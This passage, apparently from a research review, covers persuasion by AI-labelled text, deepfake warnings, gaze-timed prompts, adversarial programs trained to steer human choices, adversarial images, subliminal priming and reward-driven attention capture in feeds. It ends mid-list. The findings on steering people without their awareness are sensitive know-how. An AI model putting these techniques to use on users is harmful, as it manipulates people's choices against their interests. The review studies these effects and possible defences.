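Support rose by 9.74 points on average. Almost everyone who saw the AI label believed it (94.6%), but their support rose about as much as that of people who saw no label. The label increased persuasion by an estimated 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 1.73-point decrease to a 1.96-point increase. Even a 1.73-point decrease would have removed only about 18% of the average effect. The effects of the AI and human labels did not differ significantly either, although older participants responded less well to the AI label.

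This is good evidence against a large effect in this setting, but it may not apply to others. Gallegos and colleagues chose topics on which people had weak opinions, described the AI as an expert, and had it write in a factual style. They suspect that a label might weaken a personal, human-sounding appeal more. Also, 31% of the people who saw no label already thought an AI had written the argument.

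Other researchers have found that AI labels make people think less of a message or its source. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people judged the same arguments less persuasive with an AI label than with a human one. In another, disclosure made the source seem less competent but did not change how people rated its advice or whether they intended to use it. These results are compatible with those of Gallegos and colleagues, who measured how much messages influenced people, because the labels lowered people's perceptions of the message or source.

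Images are a different case, because people treat a photograph as evidence that something happened, and an AI-made image provides no such evidence. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 7,579 Americans saw social media posts with misleading AI-made images and said how far they believed the claims the images implied. In the first, an "AI-generated" label reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations and a "manipulated" label by 0.27. In the second, a label stating that the image was made with AI and could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34. But labels that mentioned only AI origin had little effect on whether people said they would share or like the post.

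People may also read more into the label "AI-generated" than it means. The study *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that readers doubted labelled headlines even when they were true or written by a human, because readers assumed that an AI had done all the work.

### Deepfake warnings

A warning that a video is a deepfake gives people a much better reason to disregard it, since a fake confession is no evidence of a crime. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran three experiments to test whether people do disregard such videos. They preregistered each experiment, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data.

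In the first, 175 Americans read about John Carter, a fictional local official. Of these, 75 read a warning that the next video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video", then watched Carter apparently admit to taking a bribe. The other 100, a control group, watched a version in which slot-machine noise covered the incriminating words. Everyone rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 labelled "impossible to say".

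The warned group averaged 0.87, close to "maybe yes", while the control group averaged −0.40, close to "impossible to say" (d = 0.96). More than half of the warned viewers (53.3%) rated Carter guilty and gave the content of the video as a reason, against 12.0% of the control group. Warned viewers also considered him less suitable for public office than the control group did.

Disbelief in the warning doesn't fully explain this result, because 52 of the 75 viewers said that the video was a deepfake, and their average guilt rating was also 0.87. Of those 52, 53.8% still relied on the video to conclude that Carter was guilty.

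The second experiment, with 275 people, added viewers who received no warning, as a baseline for measuring how much of the influence the warning removed. It also added a generic warning, which only asked people to be aware that deepfakes exist, and a real video of an actor performing the same script.

| Video and warning | Average guilt rating | Judged Carter guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|
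| Control video | −0.29 | 10.4% |
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 | 86.5% |
| Deepfake, generic warning | 0.73 | 62.5% |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 0.62 | 47.1% |
| Real video, no warning | 2.18 | 89.7% |
| Real video, generic warning | 1.49 | 82.1% |
| Real video, specific warning | 1.29 | 65.8% |

Without a warning, the deepfake raised the average rating by 2.14 + 0.29 = 2.43 points. With the specific warning, it raised it by 0.62 + 0.29 = 0.91 points. So:

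share removed = 1 − 0.91 ÷ 2.43 = 63%

The share is lower, at 52%, when calculated from the percentages in the last column. Both figures are approximate because each group had only 34 to 48 people. The deepfake again had some influence on the 47 viewers who saw it after either warning and accepted that it was fake. They averaged 0.43, and 44.7% of them relied on the video to judge Carter guilty.

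The generic warning did not make people more likely to think the video was a deepfake, yet it lowered their ratings of Carter's guilt almost as much as the specific warning did. It also lowered guilt ratings for the real video. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against generic warnings because they may make people distrust video in general. People also blamed Carter less when a specific warning falsely called the real confession a deepfake, which is useful to anyone who wants to dismiss genuine footage.

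Clark and Lewandowsky's third experiment used a different story, technology and country. They showed 223 people in Britain a video of Amelia Palmer, a fictional vegan influencer, confessing that someone had seen her eating meat. Among those who saw the deepfake, 87.5% of people given no warning believed the confession because of the video, compared with 56.0% of those given a specific warning. Half of the 30 warned viewers who accepted that the video was fake still relied on it. The experiment had no control video, so its results can't be used to calculate what share of the video's influence the warning removed.

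Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge a problem with how they framed the task. Participants had to judge whether Carter, a fictional character in a fictional deepfake, was guilty within the story. Some may have answered as they would about a character in a film, who can be guilty even though everyone knows the film is made up. Clark and Lewandowsky found no sign of this confusion in the written explanations, but they can't rule it out.

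The group who "believed the warning" may also have included people who were unsure, because Clark and Lewandowsky grouped "maybe" answers with "definitely". A viewer who thinks a video is only maybe fake still has some reason to suspect Carter. Many also didn't simply trust the warning. In the third experiment, only 6 of the 30 who accepted that the video was fake mentioned the warning as a reason, while 24 pointed to something in the video, such as visual defects.

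Larger experiments have since produced the same partial effect. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, including Clark and Lewandowsky, reported two with 1,250 people each in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (2026). Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake witness accuse a local politician of being the driver. A specific warning reduced the video's effect on judgements of guilt but did not eliminate it. In the second experiment, some participants also heard that the witness had fraud convictions. The warning and this information together removed only about half of the effect, compared with unwarned viewers who heard that she was a respected doctor. The warning filled the screen for at least five seconds, so a small label in a feed would probably do less. The politician was again fictional, so the framing problem remains.

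*Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), by Michael Hameleers and three colleagues, avoids that problem by studying real politicians. It reports experiments with more than 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands. According to Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, the American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the people who stormed the Capitol, and the Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, attacking immigrants. Viewers found both videos much less believable than genuine ones but still thought less of the politicians afterwards, especially if they had supported them before.

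Some viewers also read a fact-check after the video, which made them believe the video even less but did not repair the politician's reputation. General advice on spotting false news, shown beforehand, had almost no effect. However, viewers did not adopt the opinions in the videos, and their view of the politicians had largely recovered by the end of the week.

### Why fact-checker labels do better

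Fact-checker labels have a better record. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, combined 21 experiments in which 14,133 participants saw true and false news posts. Some participants saw warning labels on most of the false posts. The labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. Among those who most distrusted fact-checkers, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%.

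The labels worked even on people who distrust fact-checkers, which is surprising. *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024), from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, lists several explanations that Martel and Rand consider. People may distrust how fact-checkers choose their targets but still trust their skill. They may fear for their own reputation if they share something with a warning on it. Or the label may prompt them to look at the headline more carefully and notice other signs that it is false. Under the last two explanations, a label can work on people who don't trust whoever issued it.

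The contrast with deepfake warnings is partly due to how the effects were measured. The 27.6% is a drop relative to people who saw the same headlines without labels, not the share of the headlines' influence that the labels removed. By the same measure, the specific warning in Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment did better, because the proportion who judged Carter guilty because of the video fell from 86.5% to 47.1%, a relative drop of 46%. Martel and Rand asked whether labels help, while Clark and Lewandowsky asked whether any influence remains after a warning, and the answer to both can be yes. Rating the accuracy of a headline marked as false is also an easy test, because the label nearly gives away the answer.

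Rejecting a claim still seems to be different from undoing an impression. Suppose a headline states that a senator took a bribe, and a fact-checker marks it as false. The reader knows which way and how far to correct, because they can drop the claim and go back to what they thought before. Someone who has watched a video of that senator apparently boasting about the bribe may also have come to dislike the senator, and no label can show the viewer how much of that dislike came from the video. The fact-checks of the Pelosi and Buma videos are the clearest evidence for this difference, because the same correction reduced belief in the video but left the politician's reputation no better.

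The distinction isn't strict, though. Spearing and colleagues note that corrections in earlier research often eliminated the effect of false information on people's impressions of someone. They suggest that those studies mostly used several vague descriptions of a person's behaviour, while their deepfake made an accusation about a specific event. A viewer who rejects the accusation no longer knows who was driving the car, and may fall back on the only name they have heard. If so, a warning should work better when it comes with another explanation of what happened, which neither of their experiments provided.

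## Influence in the first second: reaction time and gaze

The labels and warnings described so far left people some time to think, but someone tapping through a shop's chat window may choose within a second or two. In Neely's experiment, people could not use what they knew when the next word followed almost at once. A standard model of quick decisions shows why slowing down weakens some kinds of steering and strengthens others.

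### When slowing down helps

The drift-diffusion model treats a choice between two options as a build-up of noisy evidence. Suppose a shopper is deciding between the headphones a shop promotes and a rival pair. A single number represents the balance of evidence. It starts at z and moves at an average rate v, called the drift, with random jitter. The shopper picks the promoted pair if the number reaches +a and the rival pair if it reaches −a. A more cautious shopper has a larger value of a, and so needs more evidence and takes longer.

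Steering can change the starting point (z) or the drift rate (v). A "bestseller" badge might bias the starting point by giving the promoted pair a head start before the shopper has read anything about it. A flattering description might bias the drift rate by adding a little evidence with every moment the shopper spends reading it.

If the shopper finds the two pairs equally good, v is 0 and the balance wanders with no preferred direction. On average it therefore ends where it started. If p is the chance that it ends at +a, then:

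p × a − (1 − p) × a = z

p = 1/2 + z/(2a)

For a drift bias with no head start, and random noise with a variance of 1 per unit of time, the formula is:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−2va))

| Bias towards the promoted pair | Chance of choosing it at a = 1 | Chance of choosing it at a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting bias (z = 0.3, v = 0) | 65% | 57.5% |
| Drift bias (z = 0, v = 0.3) | 65% | 77% |

A hasty shopper is equally likely to choose the promoted pair with a starting bias or a drift bias. Doubling the shopper's caution weakens the effect of the starting bias, because a fixed head start matters less as evidence accumulates. But it strengthens the effect of the drift bias, because the evidence itself is slanted and a careful shopper collects more of it.

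At a = 1, the two biases can be distinguished by response times but not by sales figures alone. With the starting bias, the shopper takes 0.77 time units on average to choose the promoted pair and 1.17 to choose the rival. With the drift bias, both choices take equally long on average. Doubling a, which makes the shopper more cautious, roughly quadruples the average decision time in these examples.

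Slowing down can help more when shoppers have some preference of their own, as most do. Suppose a shopper prefers the rival pair (v = −0.3), but a badge gives the promoted pair a head start of 0.3. At a = 1, the badge raises the chance of choosing the promoted pair from 35% to 51%. At a = 2, the badge raises that chance from 23% to 30%. The extra caution removes more than half of the badge's effect and also prevents some mistakes unrelated to the badge. An enforced delay would do the same only if the shopper spent it gathering evidence that the shop had not slanted.

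### Where people look

In 2010 Ian Krajbich, Carrie Armel and Antonio Rangel published a version of the model in which the drift depends on where a person is looking. Falandays, Spevack and colleagues (2021), in *Decision-Making in the Human-Machine Interface*, give the average change in evidence while a person looks at the left-hand option as:

d × (value of left − θ × value of right)

Here d sets the overall speed, and θ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the option the person is not looking at. If θ is 0.5 and both options are worth 0.5, the bracket comes to 0.25 in favour of whichever option the person is looking at, so the direction in which the evidence moves depends only on where the person is looking.

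If the left option is worth 0.8, the right one is worth 0.2, and the option not being looked at counts for half its value (θ = 0.5), looking left gives 0.7 in favour of the left. Looking right still gives 0.2 in favour of the left, because half of 0.8 is more than 0.2. In this example, gaze can slow the drift towards the better option but cannot reverse it. The model therefore predicts that directing someone's gaze will matter mainly when the options are close in value. Tavares, Perona and Rangel (2017), in *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making*, estimated θ at 0.36 for people judging which of two lines was closer to a target angle, so the discount can be fairly steep.

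Taking more time helps a shopper who looks evenly at the options. It helps much less if the top item keeps drawing their gaze against their will, because the bias then continues for as long as they look.

An experiment on sharing money gives some support to the idea that time can offset an early glance. In *Attentional priorities drive effects of time pressure on altruistic choice*, Teoh, Yao and colleagues (2020) gave 60 people either 1.5 or 10 seconds to accept or reject proposals that paid one amount to them and another to an anonymous partner. Under the short limit, people looked more at their own payoff than at their partner's for roughly the first 0.3 seconds. Those who did this more made fewer generous choices, especially under time pressure. In a further test, making people look at the partner's payoff instead of their own increased generosity, but only when time was short.

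People chose generously 37% of the time under the short time limit and 41% under the long one, but neither of two repeat studies found this difference. In Teoh and colleagues' analysis, where people looked predicted how time pressure changed their choices, but signs of a built-in intuitive preference did not, so time pressure did not simply expose a selfish instinct.

### Asking at the right moment

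In *Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze*, Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues (2015) used gaze to steer people's choices without changing anything they saw. Participants heard a statement such as "Murder is sometimes justifiable", then saw two answers on a screen, in this case "sometimes justifiable" and "never justifiable". Before each trial, the software had secretly picked one answer as the target. Once an eye tracker had recorded the participant looking at the target for at least 750 milliseconds and at the other answer for at least 250, both answers vanished and the participant had to choose.

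The 20 participants chose the target 58.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In a second experiment, 21 people could also answer before the prompt, which they did in about a fifth of trials. In the rest, they chose the target 55.4% of the time. In interviews afterwards, nobody reported noticing that the timing depended on their gaze.

The psychologists Ben Newell and Mike Le Pelley argued in 2018 that this result might be an artefact. If a participant did not look at both answers for long enough within three seconds, the prompt appeared anyway, and Pärnamets and colleagues left those trials out. Someone who already favours the other answer may barely glance at the target, so leaving out these trials could remove a disproportionate number of choices against the target.

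Suppose the timing has no effect and people choose the target in 50 of 100 trials. Sixteen trials time out, about the same rate as in the first of the two experiments, and people choose the target in only 3 of them. That leaves 47 target choices in the other 84 trials, so omitting the timed-out trials raises the rate to 56% even though the timing had no effect.

When every trial is counted, Pärnamets and colleagues' figures drop to 53.8% and 53.3%, both still reliably above chance. When Newell and Le Pelley tried to repeat the study, the effect on moral judgements disappeared once they counted every trial, but they found an effect on some perceptual judgements.

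In *Biasing Moral Decisions Using Eye Movements*, Falandays and Spivey (2020) suspected that Newell and Le Pelley's participants had firmer opinions on the statements, which came from a study of a different population. They chose new statements on which people in a pilot survey had split roughly evenly, and tested them on 56 students. The students chose the target in 62.7% of the moral trials that did not time out, but in only 52.3% of all moral trials. Even that result was marginal in a stricter analysis that allowed for differences between people and between statements. On filler questions, which the researchers had not selected for disagreement, the figure was 49%.

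Falandays and colleagues also simulated the experiment 50,000 times with the attentional model. When the simulated person strongly preferred one option, the timing raised choices of the target to only 52.0%. Leaving out the timed-out trials inflated that figure to 89.0%. This largely vindicates the criticism of the original analysis, but it also shows how a small real effect could exist alongside the artefact. When the two options were equally good, the figure was 56.1% with every trial counted.

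The best evidence for a real effect comes from the two critics. *Exploiting the dynamics of gaze to modulate the evaluation of risky prospects* (Le Pelley and Newell, 2026) reports two experiments that had 217 students in total and kept every trial. On each trial, students chose between a sure number of points and a 50% chance of a larger number. The option they chose became less generous the next time and the other more generous, until the two seemed about equally good. The software aimed to prompt students while they were looking at the sure option in one set of trials and at the gamble in another.

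The students valued a sure 100 points the same as a 50% chance of 283 when the prompts favoured the sure option, and the same as a 50% chance of 266 when the prompts favoured the gamble. Changing only when the question was asked therefore lowered the prize they would accept from the gamble by about 6%. The students understood the choices, since they picked the better option at least 95% of the time when one was clearly better.

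The last look seems to have mattered more than the total time spent looking. Students' eyes were on the target at the end of about 88% of trials, but over the whole trial they looked at the other option longer (about 0.93 seconds against 0.75). This counts against the idea that people came to prefer the target because they had seen more of it. The result fits the attentional model if people keep collecting evidence for the last option they saw after it disappears, but Le Pelley and Newell did not record gaze after that point.

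A shop with access to a phone's camera could in principle time an "Add to basket?" button in the same way, and would mostly win over customers who had nearly decided already. It could also influence customers through the controls. Falandays and colleagues altered a computer mouse so that the cursor moved slightly more easily towards one answer, which slightly affected what people chose. The effect was similar on questions where people already leaned one way.

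As a simple defence, a customer who knew about the timing could go over both options again before answering. None of these gaze experiments tested whether people told about the manipulation would do that, or whether it would work.

### Programs that learn to steer

The experimenters set the rule for timing the prompts. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, instead trained a program, which they called an adversary, to find its own way of steering people. They first trained a small neural network on records of ordinary play to predict people's choices in a task. They then trained the adversary on this simulated person, rewarding it whenever it produced the target behaviour. They tested it on real people only after this training, because it needed far more practice than volunteers could provide.

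In the first task, people repeatedly chose between a square on the left and one on the right, and a smiley face appeared when they won a cent. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 wins to each square, but its goal was to make people prefer one of them, the target. The 157 players chose the target 70% of the time. With equal wins on each side, one would expect about 50%, though Dezfouli and colleagues did not run a comparison group with randomly assigned wins.

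In simulated games, the adversary placed wins on the target square when the player was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's wins when the player was unlikely to choose that one. Once the player had settled on the target, the adversary gave wins less often and saved the rest. If the player strayed, it briefly gave more wins to bring them back. This depended on a good model of people. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm got the simulated human player to choose the target only 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the one trained on human data.

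The second task depended more on fast reactions. Players saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for nine out of ten of them but hold back for the rest. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes and had no information about how each player was doing. The 139 players who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, about 23% more than the 9.5 made when the order was random. It put more of the "hold back" shapes near the end, when players were more likely to slip, but spread them out enough to keep players from becoming alert.

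The third was a ten-round investment game. In each round the player received 20 units and could invest any part of them. The experimenters tripled the investment and passed it to the adversary, which decided how much to return. One adversary was built to earn as much as possible and played 209 people. It started with generous repayments to build trust, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that made random repayments. Another adversary was built to equalise earnings and played 155 people. It produced a smaller earnings gap than either the random partner or the profit-seeking adversary. The same technique can therefore work for the player as well as against them.

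A warning might help more in some of the three tasks than in others. Players who knew the target square could choose the other one, and investors who expected their partner to stop repaying could hold money back. But knowing that the order of the shapes was unfavourable would do little to help someone who had already started to press the space bar. Dezfouli and colleagues did not test a warning in any of the tasks.

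CSIRO (2021), the Australian research agency where Dezfouli worked, quoted him calling the research "theoretical" but its implications "potentially quite staggering". The experiments are now dated. The networks that simulated people had at most ten units in their memory layer, and the adversaries could adjust only wins, repayments or the order of shapes. The adversaries' success suggests that this kind of steering does not require an advanced system, but the size of the effects does not indicate what current AI could achieve.

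George, Iyer and colleagues examined how such adversaries change behaviour in the first two kinds of task in *Attractor Inversion* (2026). They used even smaller networks, with four units, and looked for fixed points, the levels at which a preference settles if the same event keeps happening. Under the adversary, the fixed point for going unrewarded moved from −0.24 to +1.11. If these are log-odds of choosing a given option, the chance of choosing it after a long run without reward rose from about 44% to 75%. On this account, the adversary changes how a person generally responds to winning and losing, so it does not have to push them separately on each trial.

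They also found that a person's fixed points beforehand predicted their susceptibility (a correlation of −0.60), and that 36% of people resisted. However, if susceptibility means how far someone moved from their own starting level, random errors in measuring that level would by themselves produce a negative correlation.

George and colleagues propose an audit based on this analysis. An auditor would fit a small network to each user's behaviour and flag anyone whose fixed point had drifted outside the natural range. Unlike a label, the audit would not depend on the user noticing anything. But the auditor would need access to the behavioural records and knowledge of how people behave when nobody is steering them.

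### Images altered to mislead

An adversarial image is a picture with small changes, calculated to make a computer vision system misidentify it. For years these changes seemed to affect only machines, since people often could not see them. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues tested whether the same changes could mislead people who saw a picture only briefly. They altered photographs to fool several vision systems at once, showed each photograph for less than a tenth of a second, and asked people to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

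People made more mistakes with the altered pictures. They made fewer when the researchers flipped the same changes upside down before adding them to the picture, so the pattern of the changes mattered as well as the damage they did to the picture. In another condition, the picture showed neither of the two things people could choose between, and the changes made them more likely to choose one of them.

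The effect does not require a brief display. In 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues let people look for as long as they liked at two versions of the same picture, altered in different ways, and asked a question such as which one looked more like a cat. People picked the version altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when both looked like an ordinary picture of something else. The December 2023 talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* reports that the bias grows as the changes get larger. It gives the example of a change of two brightness levels on a scale that normally has 256.

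These effects are small and come from forced choices. When people are asked which of two near-identical vases looks more like a cat, they have almost no other basis for choosing, so a faint influence can change their answer. Nobody in these experiments mistook a vase for a cat. The vision systems used to make the images are also several generations old, so the studies show that machine-made changes to images can affect people as well as machines, but not how strong the effect could be with a newer system.

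The second experiment casts doubt on the idea that slowing down is a general remedy. More time helps people correct a hasty first impression, but here the influence was still present when they looked again. In drift-diffusion terms, it probably acts more like a drift bias than a biased starting point.

### Subliminal priming and a warning that worked

The experiments on gaze, learned adversaries and altered images show an opportunity to influence people who do not know what is happening. Unlike a study of subliminal priming, they gave participants no warning, so they cannot show whether warned people respond differently from unwarned people, or that awareness fails as a defence.

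Subliminal priming uses a stimulus too brief or too well hidden for people to perceive consciously. Its reputation goes back to 1957, when the market researcher James Vicary claimed to have raised cinema sales by flashing messages about popcorn and Coca-Cola during a film. Vicary later admitted there was no sound evidence for this. Lawmakers still worry enough about subliminal techniques that the EU's AI Act bans some uses of them.

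In subliminal priming, a hidden word or digit can speed up people's responses to a related one that follows immediately. A 2009 meta-analysis by Eva Van den Bussche and colleagues found this effect across many experiments. Researchers dispute whether hidden stimuli also change what people choose or do. In 2016, Evan Weingarten and colleagues pooled 133 studies of word priming and behaviour and found an average effect of about d = 0.35, but some of these studies used words that people could see. Several well-known priming results have also failed to replicate in larger studies.

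In the experiments most relevant to shoppers, Johan Karremans and other Dutch psychologists reported in 2006 that flashing the name of a soft drink made people more likely to choose it, provided they were already thirsty. So even in a successful experiment, the hidden name seems to have directed an existing desire rather than creating one.

Thijs Verwijmeren and colleagues, including Karremans, then tested a warning about subliminal advertising. Their 2013 paper, *Warning: You Are Being Primed!*, reports that the advertising influenced the brand choices of people who received no warning but not of those who were warned. On the measure used earlier, the warning removed about 100% of the influence.

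Recomputing could explain this result, which otherwise seems to conflict with Wilson and Brekke's conditions for correction. People who never saw the brand name could not know which brand to mark down, or by how much. But someone who distrusts the first drink that comes to mind can think about which one they normally buy, a habit the flashed name has had no chance to affect. These participants also had time to do this, unlike Neely's participants or someone in the middle of pressing a space bar.

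This is the clearest case in which awareness protected people from an influence they could not perceive, and it deserves as much attention as the failures. But there is little evidence, and the effect is unreliable. If subliminal advertising often fails to change choices anyway, it will sometimes fail in a warned group by chance, and the warning will appear to be the cause. A convincing replication would need enough people to show clearly that the advertising influences an unwarned group, and that a warned group responds differently.

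## Attention capture and ranked feeds

A red badge on an app icon, unlike a hidden brand name, is in plain view, and people can know exactly why the app's designers put it there. It can still draw their attention in three ways. It may stand out from its surroundings, which psychologists call salience. It may match a goal, if the person is waiting for a reply. Or earlier badges may have led to something pleasant, so the colour now attracts their attention.

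Researchers long divided attention into two kinds, one drawn by conspicuous things and the other directed by goals. The effect of past reward fits neither category well. Massa, Crotty and colleagues (2024) explain in *Manipulating the reliability of target-color information modulates value-driven attentional capture* that even an inconspicuous object can draw attention against a person's goals because of what that person has selected before.

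### How past reward draws attention

*Pavlovian reward learning underlies value driven attentional capture* describes a two-phase test of this pull, which the psychologists Brian Anderson, Patryk Laurent and Steven Yantis devised in 2011. In the training phase, people look for a red or green circle among circles of other colours and report the orientation of a line inside it. Correct answers usually earn a large reward for one colour and a small one for the other.

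In the test phase, the rewards stop and colour no longer matters. People look for the one odd shape, such as a diamond among circles, and report the line inside it. When one of the circles has a previously rewarded colour, they respond more slowly, which suggests that their attention went to that circle first.

The rewarded colours in that experiment were not conspicuous, but *Learned Value Magnifies Salience-Based Attentional Capture* (Anderson, Laurent and Yantis, 2011) tested distractors that were conspicuous. A distractor slowed people more if its colour had earlier brought a large reward rather than a small one, though this difference faded over several hundred trials.

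*Reward can modulate attentional capture, independent of top-down set* describes a problem with the two-phase test. People spend the training phase searching for the rewarded colours, so they may have got used to selecting those colours regardless of the reward.

### When looking costs the reward

Le Pelley, Pearson and colleagues (2015) avoided this problem in *When goals conflict with values* by using a task in which people never had to look at the rewarded colour. Each display had five circles and a diamond, and people earned money by moving their eyes quickly to the diamond. One circle was coloured, and its colour signalled whether a large or a small reward was available. If people looked at that circle on the way to the diamond, they lost the reward, so the best strategy was to ignore it, especially when it signalled a large reward. But people looked at it more often when it signalled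 a large reward, and so lost more of the large rewards than of the small ones.

Watson, Pearson and colleagues (2019), in *Capture and Control*, told 30 students before they started which colour meant 500 points and which meant 10, that looking at the coloured circle would cancel the reward, and that they should therefore move their eyes straight to the diamond. They then asked questions to check that the students had understood. The students still looked at the 500-point circle more often than at the 10-point one. If individual differences follow a bell curve, the size of the effect implies that about nine in ten students did so. A second experiment with 42 students had a similar result.

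These students knew about the stimulus and the penalty for looking at it, and they had a financial reason to resist. But Watson and colleagues informed everyone, so their experiments cannot show whether the information helped. In 2015, Daniel Pearson and four colleagues compared people who had the penalty explained to them with people who did not. They found no evidence that the explanation reduced the extra pull of the high-reward circle.

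People seem to have learned more from losing the rewards than from hearing about the penalty. Pearson and Le Pelley (2020), in *Learning to avoid looking*, gave 98 students the task without mentioning the penalty. For half of them, looking at the coloured circle cancelled the reward as before. Each of the others was paired with someone in the first group and lost rewards on the same trials as that partner, regardless of where they looked.

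| Effect of looking at the coloured circle | Looked at high-reward circle | Looked at low-reward circle | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward cancelled | 12.9% of trials | 10.0% of trials | 2.9 points |
| No effect on reward | 16.4% of trials | 10.0% of trials | 6.4 points |

If the difference in the last column measures the extra pull of a large reward, experiencing the penalty reduced that pull by about 55% (1 − 2.9/6.4). This figure is rough because the difference between the two groups was barely statistically significant. The students also had 480 trials in which to learn, with immediate feedback on each one.

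People do have some control over where they look, but it takes mental effort. In Watson and colleagues' experiments, the high-reward circle drew students' eyes even more when they had to remember five or six digits during the task instead of one. When both coloured circles appeared together, most or all of the extra looks went to the high-reward one.

Controlling attention also takes time. *Don't let it distract you* describes an experiment in which the experimenters told people to ignore a reward signal. The signal did not stand out, because every shape had a colour, but it still captured their gaze, particularly when their first eye movement was fast. *Deficit in attentional capture by social-value related conditioned stimuli* reports a similar pattern for signals of social reward. People without depressive symptoms looked more at the high-value signal in the faster three-quarters of their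 first eye movements, but not in the slowest quarter.

*Testing reward‐cue attentional salience* raises the possibility that telling people to ignore a colour backfires by making them attend to it, much as telling them not to think of a white bear brings one to mind. That can't fully explain why people looked more at the high-reward circle, because those who received no such instruction did so too.

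### Specific warnings and goals

A more specific warning worked better. In *Prospective Distractor Information Reduces Reward-Related Attentional Capture*, Mahlberg, Pearson and colleagues (2024) explained the penalty to 35 students and then had them do the same task. Before half of the trials, a message described what was coming, such as a blue circle. Before the other half, it announced only that the next trial was about to start. The usual difference between the high-reward and low-reward circles remained after the general message but almost disappeared after the specific one.

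However, the specific message did not reduce how often people looked at the coloured circles overall. People looked less at the high-reward circle but more at the low-reward one. In two online experiments that measured how much the circles slowed people's responses, specific messages also reduced or eliminated the extra effect of a high reward. In the second experiment, a coloured distractor still slowed people compared with a display that had none.

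Mahlberg and colleagues offer two explanations. People may look at the circle partly to find out how much they could win, and they already know this once they have read the message. Or they may try harder to resist when they know that a large reward is at stake, which would also explain why they were less careful about the low-reward circle. The message was accurate and appeared more than two seconds before the display, so people had time to use it, whereas a user of a social media app rarely knows what the next post will look like.

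Thinking about a conflicting goal may help too. In *Seeing conflict*, Vogt, Bajandouh and Butler (2025) asked some students how Facebook distracted them from studying and others how it helped them study. The word "Facebook" or a meaningless string of letters then appeared on one side of a screen for a quarter of a second, followed by a target on the same side or the other. Students who had thought about distraction shifted their attention away from the word relative to the letters, by about 17 milliseconds on average. The other students did not, but the word had not attracted their attention either, so the study could not test whether awareness removes capture.

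Another of Vogt and colleagues' experiments is better evidence because the letters it used, which could earn tokens in a game, did attract the attention of the 49 student participants. The attraction weakened during periods when the students knew that responding to a particular letter would lose them tokens. In Le Pelley and colleagues' task, by contrast, the coloured circle still signalled that a large reward was available. Knowledge may reduce attention capture more when people know that the stimulus itself signals a loss than when they know only that looking at it brings a penalty.

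### Learning to suppress a distractor

Nicholas Gaspelin, Steven Luck and colleagues found evidence that people can sometimes learn to suppress a conspicuous distractor. In an experiment that *Terms of debate* describes, people searched for a known shape, such as a green diamond, while one of the other shapes had a distinctive colour that stayed the same throughout. Their first eye movement landed on this distractor less often than on an average ordinary shape, which suggests suppression, although some researchers question whether the ordinary shapes are a fair baseline. *Signal suppression makes search less effortful* reports the same pattern, with more suppression of the more conspicuous distractors.

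According to the theory behind this work, a conspicuous object automatically produces a signal to attend to it, but people can suppress that signal before their attention moves. *Re-examining electrophysiological evidence for proactive suppression of salient visual distractors* sets out the main condition, which is that people have to be looking for a particular feature ("find the circle"), because someone looking for whatever stands out cannot easily tell the target from the distractor.

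Other kinds of regularity help less. In *Statistical regularities bias overt attention*, people looked less at a distractor when it appeared in its most common location, but it still captured their gaze there. *Top-down control of saccades requires inhibition of suddenly appearing stimuli* found that a suddenly appearing item biased people's eye movements even when they knew in advance where both the item and their target would be. In *Overt attentional capture by reward-related stimuli overcomes inhibitory suppression*, Pearson, Watson and colleagues found that signals of reward still captured people's gaze under conditions that let them suppress a merely conspicuous distractor.

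A person who opens an app to find a message from a particular friend has a reasonable chance of ignoring a familiar badge. Someone who opens it to see what is new is looking for whatever stands out, so they will probably fail to suppress the badge.

### From a glance to a session

A ranked feed orders posts by a prediction, often of engagement such as clicks, likes and time spent. The laboratory experiments are only indirect evidence about such feeds because they measured where people looked in the first moments after a display appeared. In Pearson and Le Pelley's study, a large reward added only about three to six looks per hundred trials. A glance at a badge has almost no effect on the user unless they then open the app and keep scrolling.

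The experiments also used colours with fixed values, whereas posts in a feed vary constantly. Pearson and Harris note in *Attentional capture by signals of reward influences value-based decision-making* that susceptibility to this kind of capture predicts some real behaviour related to addiction and compulsivity, but that the mechanism linking them is unclear. So the experiments give good reason to doubt that knowledge stops the first glance, but they leave open whether it can stop a person from scrolling.

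Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model the scrolling itself. They compare it to eating from a bowl of potato chips at a party. A host who sees the bowl empty may refill it, although the guest was hoping someone would take it away. In the model, each user has an impulsive self, which reacts to the current post, and a reflective self, which looks ahead. The model treats the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants. It has four parameters:

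- v is the average value of a post to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time it takes to view one post.
- q is the chance, after each post, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the chance that a post appeals to the impulsive self, in which case the user moves on to the next one automatically.

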